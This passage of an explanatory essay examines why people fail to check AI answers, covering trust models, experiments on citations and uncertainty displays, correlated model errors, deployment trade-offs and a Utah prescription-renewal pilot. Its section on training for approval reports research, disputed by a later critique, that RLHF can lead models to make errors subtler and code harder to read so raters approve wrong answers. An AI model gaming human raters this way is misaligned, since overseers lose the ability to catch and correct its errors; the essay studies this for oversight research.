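Users base their estimate of p largely on experience, and a good record lowers it. Parasuraman and Manzey, in a 2010 review of research on automation that both Marcoccia and colleagues and Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cite, describe how people scrutinise an automated aid less as their trust in it grows. Trattner, who studies information science at the University of Bergen, turns this into a formula:

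perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + answers seen to be right) ÷ (κ + answers seen)

Here κ (kappa) measures how much weight a person gives to what they were told about the system, expressed as a number of answers. Suppose a developer says a system is right 90% of the time, and a user gives that claim as much weight as ten answers they have seen. After seeing 24 answers, all of them right, the user thinks the system is right (9 + 24) ÷ 34, or about 97%, of the time. The perceived error rate has dropped from 10% to about 3%, so a check seems worth less than a third of what it did at first.

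Checking less is sensible if the system rarely makes errors, but a short run of right answers is weak evidence of that. A system that gets one answer in 50 wrong still has about a 62% chance of getting 24 in a row right.

The formula also assumes that users find out which answers were right. Trattner's model describes training exercises in which a correct explanation follows every answer. In everyday use, people learn about the errors they catch and the ones that cause obvious trouble. Someone who reads a false claim about Ines Hallworth, believes it and moves on will probably remember the chatbot as helpful. Errors that users don't check for can therefore increase their trust, which makes them less likely to check the next answer.

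In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much feedback matters. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. Students in a trial run had averaged 47% on these questions, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The fifth conversation tested how much they still trusted it.

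When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, people did not learn from four conversations that the always-wrong assistant was unreliable. It persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

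Participants mostly trusted the assistant from the start, rather than coming to trust it gradually, and lost trust only when they saw it fail. In another of the experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. New chatbot users may therefore check very little even at first, which leaves little room for their checking to decline. However, the track records were only four conversations long, and people who use the same assistant for months will discover some of its mistakes.

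Slow and one-sided checks are a more serious problem because users need feedback to learn when to distrust a system. They get the least practice on tasks where its errors are hardest to find. The owner of the photographs soon finds out when a script fails and learns to test the next one, but the tenant may receive 20 translated letters without discovering that two were wrong.

Trattner cites research in which people who had experienced an automated aid's mistakes checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. This suggests that on-screen notices, like those OpenAI relied on in the Georgia case, prompt less checking than experiencing one memorable error does.

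### Tasks that can be completed by copying

Whether people check also depends on what they are asked to do with the answer. Trattner calls a task copyable if a person can complete it correctly by repeating a correct AI answer. To complete a check-requiring task correctly, a person has to examine the evidence even when the AI's answer is right.

In Trattner's example, someone claims that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only evidence is a trial with trained athletes. An AI assistant correctly concludes that the evidence is insufficient. A person asked whether the evidence supports the claim can copy that answer without reading about the trial.

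In the check-requiring version, the person sees a list of changes to the trial and picks which would change the verdict. The options include running the trial for ten weeks instead of eight, which wouldn't matter, and studying adults who don't exercise regularly, which would. The assistant's verdict doesn't contain this answer, so the person has to compare the people in the trial with the people in the claim.

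Many jobs that are supposed to include a human check can be done by accepting the model's answers without checking them. A clerk who must press "approve" beside each of a model's 400 contract dates can do so without opening a contract. If the clerk has to type each date from the contract before seeing the model's version, they have to find the page, which uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

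Trattner writes the chance that a person checks as

q = T + (1 − T) × h

In this model, when people can copy an assistant's answer without checking it, they are less likely to check if the assistant seems reliable or checking takes more effort, and more likely to check if they are confident in their own judgment. If the task requires checking, everyone checks, regardless of the assistant's reputation.

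Trattner simulated people working through 24 claims, using 1,000 sets of assumptions. When the task could be completed by copying the assistant's answers, the simulated people checked on average 16% of the claims if they had been told the assistant was always right, 40% if they had heard that it made errors but never saw one, and 57% if it did make errors. When the task required checking, they checked 100%, which follows directly from the simulation's formula.

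These percentages describe simulated people, and Trattner says they are not evidence about real ones. The model assumes that doubt leads to checking, so the simulation couldn't have found otherwise. The model is useful mainly because it makes predictions that an experiment could refute. For example, it predicts that telling people about an assistant's errors will improve their later unaided judgment if the task is copyable, but will make no difference if the task already requires a check.

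The prediction is about later judgment because Trattner thinks people learn to check answers by checking them. Trattner cites a randomised experiment in which school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in an exam without it than students who had practised without one. If the same is true of judging evidence, a low checking rate now will reduce the detection rate later, because people will have had less practice.

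The assumption most likely to fail outside a laboratory is that people will honestly do a task that requires checking. A hurried clerk can guess, and anyone with a second chatbot can paste in the question about the sports drink and copy the reply.

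## Tools that help people check, and training that makes errors harder to see

Developers can also try to make checking easier, so that fewer people skip it. An answer can come with an explanation, links to sources or a score for how sure the model is, and a second model can look for errors in the first one's work. Any of these aids could lower c, the effort a check takes, or raise d, the chance that a check finds an error, but it could also just make the answer look better supported. Researchers can test which happens by counting separately how many right and wrong answers people accept with and without the aid. If the aid helps people check, they will reject more of the wrong answers and still accept the right ones. If they accept more of both, the aid has only raised their confidence.

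### Explanations

In Fok and Weld's review, the explanations that clearly helped were ones people could use to verify the answer. Of the 24 explanations that people couldn't use this way, 18 showed which parts of the input influenced the model most, for example by highlighting words.

The encyclopaedia sentence that gives Einstein's birthplace helps a reader check whether the model's answer is correct. The highlighted praise in the film review may accurately show why the model classed the review as favourable, but it doesn't show whether that classification is correct. In experiments, such highlights helped people no more than seeing the model's confidence did.

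Fok and Weld therefore argue that an explanation needn't describe how the model reached its answer, at least for someone deciding about a single case. Suppose a chatbot solves an equation and then writes out a derivation that it never used. A pupil can still follow the derivation line by line and check whether the answer is right.

Higher scores when an AI explains its answers don't prove that people are checking them. If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 90%, any explanation that persuades the person to accept every answer will raise their score to 90%, even though they catch none of the AI's errors.

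### Citations and trust

A citation should make an answer easier to check, because the user no longer has to find the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested what people do with citations by having 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned people to see answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some people got links to web pages relevant to the answer, while others got links from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax.

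Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

The paper concludes that even random citations increased trust, but the gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Still, people apparently trusted answers with irrelevant links at least as much as answers with no links, even though the links gave them a reason to doubt the answers.

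Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, but the group checked only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about one in ten. "Checking" meant resting the mouse on the citation number to see the web address, so the figures don't show how many people opened or read the page. People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because doubt had led them to check. Those who checked a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

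Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, found similarly low rates of hovering over and clicking on references across nine chatbots. They asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of the chatbots' answers, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Twelve students are too few to compare the systems reliably, and a student who already knows the answer has little reason to open a link. But these students were asked to judge accuracy, unlike most chatbot users.

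### A source that exists and a source that supports the claim

Suppose a chatbot cites a local newspaper article for its statement that Ines Hallworth, the invented councillor, left her firm after a quarrel. The article may not exist, may report only that she left, or may report the quarrel and be wrong. A user who opens the link can see whether the article exists and reports the quarrel, but needs another source to find out whether the newspaper was right.

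Users can't reliably judge whether a page is relevant by how respectable its web address looks. Ouyang and Narechania graded 1,517 references that the nine chatbots gave in July 2025, scoring each of several qualities out of four. Qwen's references had the second-highest average for authority (3.22) but the lowest for relevance (2.03), while Mistral's had the lowest for authority (2.36) and nearly the highest for relevance (3.48). Pages that didn't exist or wouldn't open got the minimum score for relevance, so Qwen's low average may partly reflect missing pages. The grades also don't show whether a relevant page supported the particular claim beside the link.

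In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the website then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant links weren't sources in the usual sense. Users can't tell from a numbered citation whether the model used the page or a program attached it afterwards.

A chatbot can make it easier to check whether a source supports a claim by quoting the sentence it relies on. If the quotation beside the claim about Hallworth is "Ms Hallworth left the practice in March", the reader can see at once that it doesn't mention the quarrel. Translating back has the same advantage, because it gives a doctor two English sentences to compare. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear on the page by searching for an exact match, but the reader still has to consider whether the next paragraph of the article changes the meaning.

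### Showing how sure the model is

If a display marked the answers likely to be wrong, users could check only those. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three such displays on 192 people who didn't work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from the same prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web.

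One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step. A third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

The scores for whole answers and for steps came from asking the model how sure it was. The score for a word came from the probabilities the model had assigned while writing it. Models write words in pieces, and the formula was

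uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log-probability of the word's pieces)

If a word has two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its uncertainty is 1 − √0.36, or 40%. This measures how little probability the model gave the word, not how likely the claim is to be false. The uncertainty can be high when the model splits its probability between "big" and "large", and low when it repeats a popular medical myth.

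People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI on 73.0% of questions, compared with 67.4% for those who weren't shown uncertainty. Their agreement was about six percentage points higher whether the AI was right or wrong. Half the AI's answers were wrong, so people's extra right and wrong answers roughly cancelled out, and accuracy didn't improve.

The diagram of reasoning steps made people check less, though it didn't make them agree more. They clicked links at a rate of 0.32 per question instead of 0.56, and searched the web at a rate of 0.25 instead of 0.34. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere. That would save people effort if the confidence scores were reliable, but models' scores for wrong answers are often too high. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was 65.7% without any display and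 between 61.7% and 64.8% with one.

The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. A model with better-calibrated scores might help more, but users would still need some way to know that the scores were well calibrated.

### AI assistants for people who check

An AI assistant can also do part of the checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for people who judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini are accurate. It searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply, and gives a verdict with a confidence score. On 1,918 sentences, its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, more often than people's. But on the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence scores, people working without the assistant did better than it did.

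Jain and colleagues then showed groups of people different parts of the assistant's work on those 280 sentences. When the assistant's verdict was right, people who saw only the search results and quotations, not the verdict, were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

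With the quotations, people had evidence to check instead of a verdict to copy. Jain and colleagues raised overall accuracy to 91.3% by letting the assistant decide the easier sentences and having people with quotations decide the other 280. But in a later round, when the people had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

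In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including factual questions and ones that required people to spot deception by a model or recognise unsafe plans by AI agents. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer.

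In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers were in random order, so people couldn't tell which was the model's top answer. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

These results can both be true because people did better on the questions Sonnet got right, and there were more of those. Scaled to 1,000 questions, the figures are roughly as follows.

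| People's correct answers | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With the three possible answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

People gained 48 correct answers on questions that Sonnet could already answer and lost 56 on questions it got wrong. The second column of figures matters more to an organisation that would otherwise use Sonnet's answers, because a person adds nothing by agreeing with a right answer. The number of errors people could have corrected fell from 127 to 71.

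The other kind of help split each question into smaller tasks and left the uncertain ones to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell again, from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one set of questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the smaller tasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. People also became worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans. Their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9% with this help and to 81.2% with the three possible answers.

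Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. On two sets of factual questions, the model that defined "right" and "wrong" could search the web but the assistant couldn't, so the advice people saw was sometimes worse than the model's own answer. Still, the drop on wrong answers fits what Jain and colleagues found when people could see the assistant's reasoning and verdict.

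Choosing between the person's answer and the model's is also difficult. If someone could always pick whichever was right, unaided people and Sonnet together would score 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tested many ways of choosing, mostly by comparing how confident the person and the model were. Even with the best method for each combination of task and model, the result averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the two did better alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study on other tasks, reports a gain of only 0.4 points over AI alone. In that study, the AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of questions.

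### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

A user with no expert to ask can put the same question to another chatbot. This takes little effort, but it reveals fewer errors when the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, the second model would also be wrong on only one in ten of the first one's errors. When errors have a correlation φ, the chance becomes

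P(second wrong, given first wrong) = p + φ × (1 − p)

Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. If each model were wrong on 10% of questions, the second would be wrong on 64% of the questions the first got wrong. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, which would give 47% at the same error rate. Shi and colleagues chose difficult questions, so the correlations may differ for everyday requests. But they suggest why a person can be a more useful second opinion than another model of similar accuracy.

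Comparing two models' answers can warn a user of an error when the models disagree, but models often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user wouldn't have known which one to believe.

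Some models share errors because one derives from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two related models from Meta and found that, when both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Models from different companies can also agree closely, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so using a stronger model to check the first doesn't necessarily make the check more independent.

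For some requests, multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, because every model sees the same tempting wrong option. Three chatbots each invented a different title for Kalai's dissertation, so a user who asked all three would have known something was wrong. Asking a second model is more likely to expose a detail the first made up than a popular misconception both have learned.

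An AI tool can help people check an answer by pointing to something they can test. If it reports that a program crashes on an empty list, the programmer can try one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes models trained to find such faults. According to Jain and colleagues, these critics did better than individual people, but people working with a critic did no better than the critic alone. If the critic reports no faults, the programmer has nothing to test and must decide whether to trust it.

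### Training on approval

Training, unlike these aids, can change what kinds of error a model makes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward a model for the kinds of answers people rate highly. If the raters miss some errors, training can reward the model for making them.

In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, 30 have an obvious error and ten have a subtle one. Raters approve 90% of the right answers, 10% of those with obvious errors and 70% of those with subtle errors, so they approve 54 + 3 + 7, or 64 answers. Training then turns 20 of the obvious errors into subtle ones, which can happen without anyone intending it. The model is still right 60 times, but raters now approve 54 + 1 + 21, or 76 answers. The share of wrong answers they approve has risen from 25% to 55%.

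Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training made the errors of two small models harder for people to catch. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and in the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write tests for it. Training raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the experiment, but barely made the models more accurate. The share of wrong programs that students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong answers about the passages, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one source of ratings and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

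The students put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests. But the programs had become harder to read, with fewer separate, named parts, so the students relied on tests instead. One of these programs passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

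These results are in serious doubt. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs in the code that they said made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They acknowledge that this evidence is partial, because they didn't redo everything, but argue that the bugs are enough to threaten the conclusions.

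The programming experiment also used a very narrow reward. Wen and colleagues had no large collection of human ratings for programs, so they approximated how students judge code by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests. It isn't surprising that the model learned to pass simple tests. The mechanism in the invented example remains possible, but the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces it.

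### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues compared successive versions of several model families in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to Library Learning Space's summary, the larger and more refined versions were more accurate but declined fewer questions, so a greater share of their failures were wrong answers. Such failures are harder to notice, because any user can see a refusal but may have to check an answer to find out that it is wrong.

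According to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, people's expectations about where the models would fail also didn't match where they did fail. Users who check only the answers to questions they think are hard will therefore miss errors on easy ones. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that users can't be expected to correct the errors, because they trust the models too much and don't recognise wrong results.

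The models in that study are now old, and the loss of refusals wasn't permanent. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer far more short factual questions than the older o4-mini did, though that doesn't make its remaining errors easier to find.

### Rewarding answers that people can judge correctly

Developers could instead train models for legibility, so that people can find the errors in their answers. They would need a measure other than approval. In the invented example, raters approved more answers after training but judged fewer correctly. They rightly approved 54 answers both before and after training, but the number they rightly rejected fell from 30 to 18. A developer who rewarded correct judgements would have seen the score drop from 84 to 72.

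The developer can count correct judgements only if it already knows which answers are right. That is practical for programs with thorough tests, but not for a private accusation against Hallworth. Legibility also depends on the reader. A program divided into short, named parts is easier for a computer science student to follow, but may mean nothing to the owner of the photographs.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being right instead of for winning approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Because of the critique, the study's other results need the same caution, but this result at least fits the argument that the problem is what developers reward.

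The findings on AI assistants also complicate training, because the people who rate answers may use such assistants too. Shi and colleagues warn that if assistance leads raters to repeat a model's errors, feedback that people have reviewed may still reward wrong or unsafe behaviour. They recommend further work on assistants that show evidence without giving a verdict, and on asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice.

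## The argument from checking to deployment decisions

Developers may one day train models whose mistakes are easy to spot. Until then, deployers have to decide how freely to release the models they have, and many would start from how easily users can check the answers. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The model sometimes makes mistakes in this use, and the mistakes do harm.
2. Someone can stop a mistake only by finding it before anyone acts on the answer.
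3. Where checking is cheap, users will check.
4. A deployer can therefore release the model more freely where checking is cheap, and needs other safeguards where it isn't.

By this reasoning, a company can let anyone use a model to write short scripts for renaming photographs, but a housing charity that uses one to translate letters for tenants has to do more than print a warning under each translation. Both conclusions seem sensible, but the argument for them is weaker, and a deployer who applied that argument to other uses could make the wrong decision.

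### When a good record is enough

A model might become as accurate as a calculator, so that nobody needs to check its answers, however much work checking takes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest that losing the skill of mental arithmetic may matter little because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm. They don't think this argument covers language models, which are not yet reliably correct across the many skills people hand over to them.

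A good record can still be a reason to rely on a model. The tenant needs a correct letter, and a model that is almost never wrong will provide one even though the tenant can't check it. But it is hard to show that errors are that rare. If testers examine n randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred flawless translations therefore support a claim that the error rate is below about 1%. A hospital that would tolerate one dangerous error in 10,000 would need a bilingual person to check about 30,000 translations and find no errors.

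A model's test results also predict its later answers less well than a calculator's do, because a calculator adds every pair of numbers by the same procedure. A model that has correctly translated 300 letters about rent may still mistranslate one about a disputed deposit, and the developer may replace the model with a new version next month. A deployer can rely on a model's test record if the tests covered the same use and the same version. Nobody can build such a record for rumours about private people, because testers have no ground truth to compare the answers with.

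### Finding an error in time

Someone needs to find an error before its damage becomes permanent, but not necessarily before anyone acts on it. The owner of the photographs may notice after a week that the script has muddled the file names, and restore them from a backup. A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose after the doctor has signed the prescription.

Deployers who can't make an answer easy to check may be able to make the resulting action easy to undo. For example, a program that tidies an inbox can move unwanted messages to a folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. Users then only have to notice within that time that a message is missing, rather than review the program's choices.

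### Relying on users to check

In experiments on automation bias, people often accepted wrong answers that they could have tested in seconds, which is evidence against the claim that users will check where checking is easy. The maze experiments support a weaker claim, that people check more as checking gets easier. That helps a deployer choose between two designs for the same product, but not predict how many users will check the answers from either one. The deployer has to measure that, for instance by recording how many people try a script on copies of their files before running it on the originals.

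Some companies require users to check the AI's answers as a condition of use. This is reasonable for a programmer, who can run the code and will lose an evening's work if it fails. A tenant who asks the AI for a date can't check the answer, so the requirement only shifts the blame for a wrong date onto the tenant.

Governments do something similar when they require an official to oversee an algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee the algorithms effectively. Green concludes from the evidence that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can therefore legitimise flawed systems.

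Suppose an agency buys a program that flags benefit claims as fraudulent. Critics object that it makes too many mistakes, and the agency replies that an official approves every decision. If the official sees only that the program flagged a claim and has two minutes to review it, the approvals will catch few mistakes. But the agency still has an answer for its critics, and it can blame the official when a claimant wrongly loses money. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for AI in government, and thinks the assumption behind it deserves much closer scrutiny.

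Requiring human review, like showing a warning on the screen, can raise the checking rate but not the detection rate. Green's criticism is strongest against untested oversight and much weaker against a check with a known detection rate, such as a trial run that exposes most faulty scripts.

### Counting the errors that get through

Even if users did check wherever checking took little effort, those uses wouldn't necessarily be safer, because the uncaught error rate, p × (1 − q × d), also depends on how often the model is wrong (p). The figures in this table are invented.

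| Use | Error rate (p) | Checking rate (q) | Detection rate (d) | Uncaught error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10% | 90% | 80% | 2.8% |
| Translation | 2% | 30% | 20% | 1.9% |
| Code from a better model | 5% | 50% | 80% | 3.0% |

In the first row, 100 of every 1,000 programs are faulty. Users check 90 of those and find the fault in 72, so 28 go undetected. Of 1,000 translations, 20 are wrong. Readers check six of those 20 and find about one error, so about 19 go undetected. The translations are much harder to check, yet fewer bad ones reach people who act on them.

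In the third row, a new model has halved the error rate for code, and users have responded by checking half the programs instead of nine in ten. As a result, more faulty programs get through than before. The new model is an improvement as long as users check at least 55% of its programs, so a deployer should measure the checking rate again after improving its model.

The formula also shows which improvements would help most. If the charity persuaded twice as many tenants to check their translations, the uncaught rate would fall only from 1.9% to 1.8%, because their checks catch so few errors. Halving the model's error rate would lower it to 0.9%. For code, raising detection from 80% to 95% with better tests would nearly halve the uncaught rate.

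The formula uses the simplifying assumption that users check good and bad outputs equally often. In practice a strange-looking program attracts more attention, so users may catch more of the obvious faults than the formula predicts.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If an uncaught fault in a script costs $100 on average and an uncaught error in a tenant's translated letter costs $3,000, the expected loss is $2.80 per script and about $56 per letter. The letters do 20 times the damage even though their uncaught error rate is lower. *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* recommends plotting each use by how much harm an error does and how hard the output is to check, and avoiding uses where both are high. For pictures, both are low. Code could go anywhere on the plot, since an experienced programmer can fix most mistakes in a routine program, while a beginner shouldn't be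 generating code for a safety-critical system. But the plot leaves out how often errors occur, so a very accurate translator and a very poor one would be in the same place.

A loss should count for less if it can be undone. With a backup that recovers nine-tenths of the $100, the expected loss per script drops to 28 cents. But a tenant who moves out on the wrong day may not get the flat back, so the same reduction may not apply.

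A total in dollars also doesn't show who bears the loss. The owner of the photographs chose to run the script, but Ines Hallworth, the invented councillor, had no such choice. A deployer therefore has reason to require a lower uncaught error rate when the harm falls on people who had no say, even if the expected loss is the same.

### Four zones

The formula assumes that the deployer has good intentions. Catalini and colleagues instead ask what firms will do if they follow their own interests. They sort all work by whether AI can do it cheaply and whether people can afford to verify the result.

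| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The photo script belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone. A haircut is hard to automate but easy to judge in a mirror, so it belongs in the Human Artisan Zone. A teacher's influence on a young musician might belong in the Pure Tacit Zone. Catalini and colleagues worry about the Runaway Risk Zone, where an AI agent might, for example, manage a pension fund for 20 years at almost no cost while nobody can afford to check whether the fund is managed well. They expect this zone to grow, because computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making automation cheaper while verification still takes human time and experience.

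They argue that deploying unverified systems then becomes "privately rational". A firm keeps everything it saves by not checking but bears only part of the harm. Let s be the share of the loss that falls on the firm. By the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, the firm will check only if

c < s × p × d × L

Suppose a check costs $5 and finds half of all errors, one output in 50 is wrong, and an error costs $2,000. The check prevents $20 in losses on average, so it is worth making. But a firm that bears only a tenth of the loss saves $2 and will skip the check. A competitor that keeps checking has higher costs and may lose customers. Catalini and colleagues call the harm that firms push onto everyone else a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the bad output looks like useful work when it arrives.

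This result comes from a model and depends on the assumption that checking will stay expensive. Automatic tests and formal proofs have made some checks much cheaper. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* reports that Catalini pointed to the flash crash of 2010, when complex automated systems failed in financial markets in ways that people didn't fully understand. The crash illustrates hidden risk, but one episode can't show that firms in general will stop checking. Customers and courts can also raise s.

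The model also covers the supply of people who can check. Experts learn their trade partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs will have fewer experienced checkers later. Murray repeats a finding, from research the paper cites, that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 16%. The decline could have other causes, and it will take years to tell whether it has led to a shortage of checkers.

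### Safeguards when users can't check

The charity could have a bilingual worker read every translation before the tenant sees it. At five minutes a letter, checking 800 letters a day would take ten people working seven-hour days, and the model would no longer save much money. Experts also defer to machines, as the radiologists did, so the worker should note the important dates from the original before opening the translation, which would add time to each check.

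Auditing a sample takes less work. If the worker reads 50 randomly chosen letters a week and 2% of all translations are wrong, there is a 64% chance that the sample contains at least one bad letter. If a faulty update pushes the error rate up to 10%, the chance rises to more than 99%. Audits are therefore good at catching a sudden deterioration but poor at finding rare errors. They don't help a tenant whose bad letter wasn't in the sample, unless the charity rereads the other letters.

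A model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by handing the case to a person. Suppose a model would mistranslate 20 of 1,000 letters. If it declines the 100 it is least confident about, and these include 12 of the 20, then eight of the remaining 900 are wrong and the error rate drops from 2% to 0.9%. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the declined letters will include only about two of the 20, and the error rate will stay at about 2%. Testers can tell which is the case by counting errors in the letters it does translate.

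Narrowing the model's scope works similarly but doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The charity might use the model for letters about repairs and send anything about eviction to an interpreter. A person or program still has to recognise which letters are about eviction.

A delay helps only if someone uses the time to check. A bank that holds a large transfer for a day gives the customer a chance to see it and object. But holding the tenant's translation for a day doesn't help unless a bilingual person looks at it in the meantime.

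Liability and insurance compensate the people harmed by errors and give the firm a reason to look for errors, though they don't find any themselves. Catalini expects companies to profit by underwriting what their AI systems do, which he calls "liability as a service". An insurer has to estimate p and L to set a premium, so it may insist on audits that a firm would otherwise skip. But people make claims only for harm that they notice and can trace to its cause. A tenant who loses a flat because of a mistranslated date and never learns why won't file a claim. So insurers could easily underestimate the risk from errors that users can't detect.

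### Prescription renewals in Utah

The US state of Utah has been trying most of these safeguards at once. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through an AI service called Doctronic. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the patient confirms their identity and answers a chatbot's questions about their medicines and health, and the system looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors. Patients know how they feel, but few can tell whether their kidneys still clear a drug as well as they did last year.

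State officials waived some rules for the pilot. The list of medicines is limited to about 190 drugs for long-term conditions and leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The system can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) sets out three phases for the release. In phase one, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards. In phase three, doctors review a random sample of renewals. Reviewing a renewal afterwards can't stop the patient from taking the first pill, but it may stop them from taking the rest.

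Accounts differ on how much review each phase requires. Healthesystems says phase one covers the first 250 patients, whereas Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says it covers the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The difference matters because even 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the rate of such errors is probably below 1.2%. If the 250 cover every class of drug, the doctors will have seen very few renewals of some medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a looser version of phase two, in which the company checks 10% of cases.

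On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That is a reasonable defence of phase one, but it can't justify the later phases, in which the system sends renewals to the pharmacy without waiting for a doctor's review.

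#### What the doctors' reviews show

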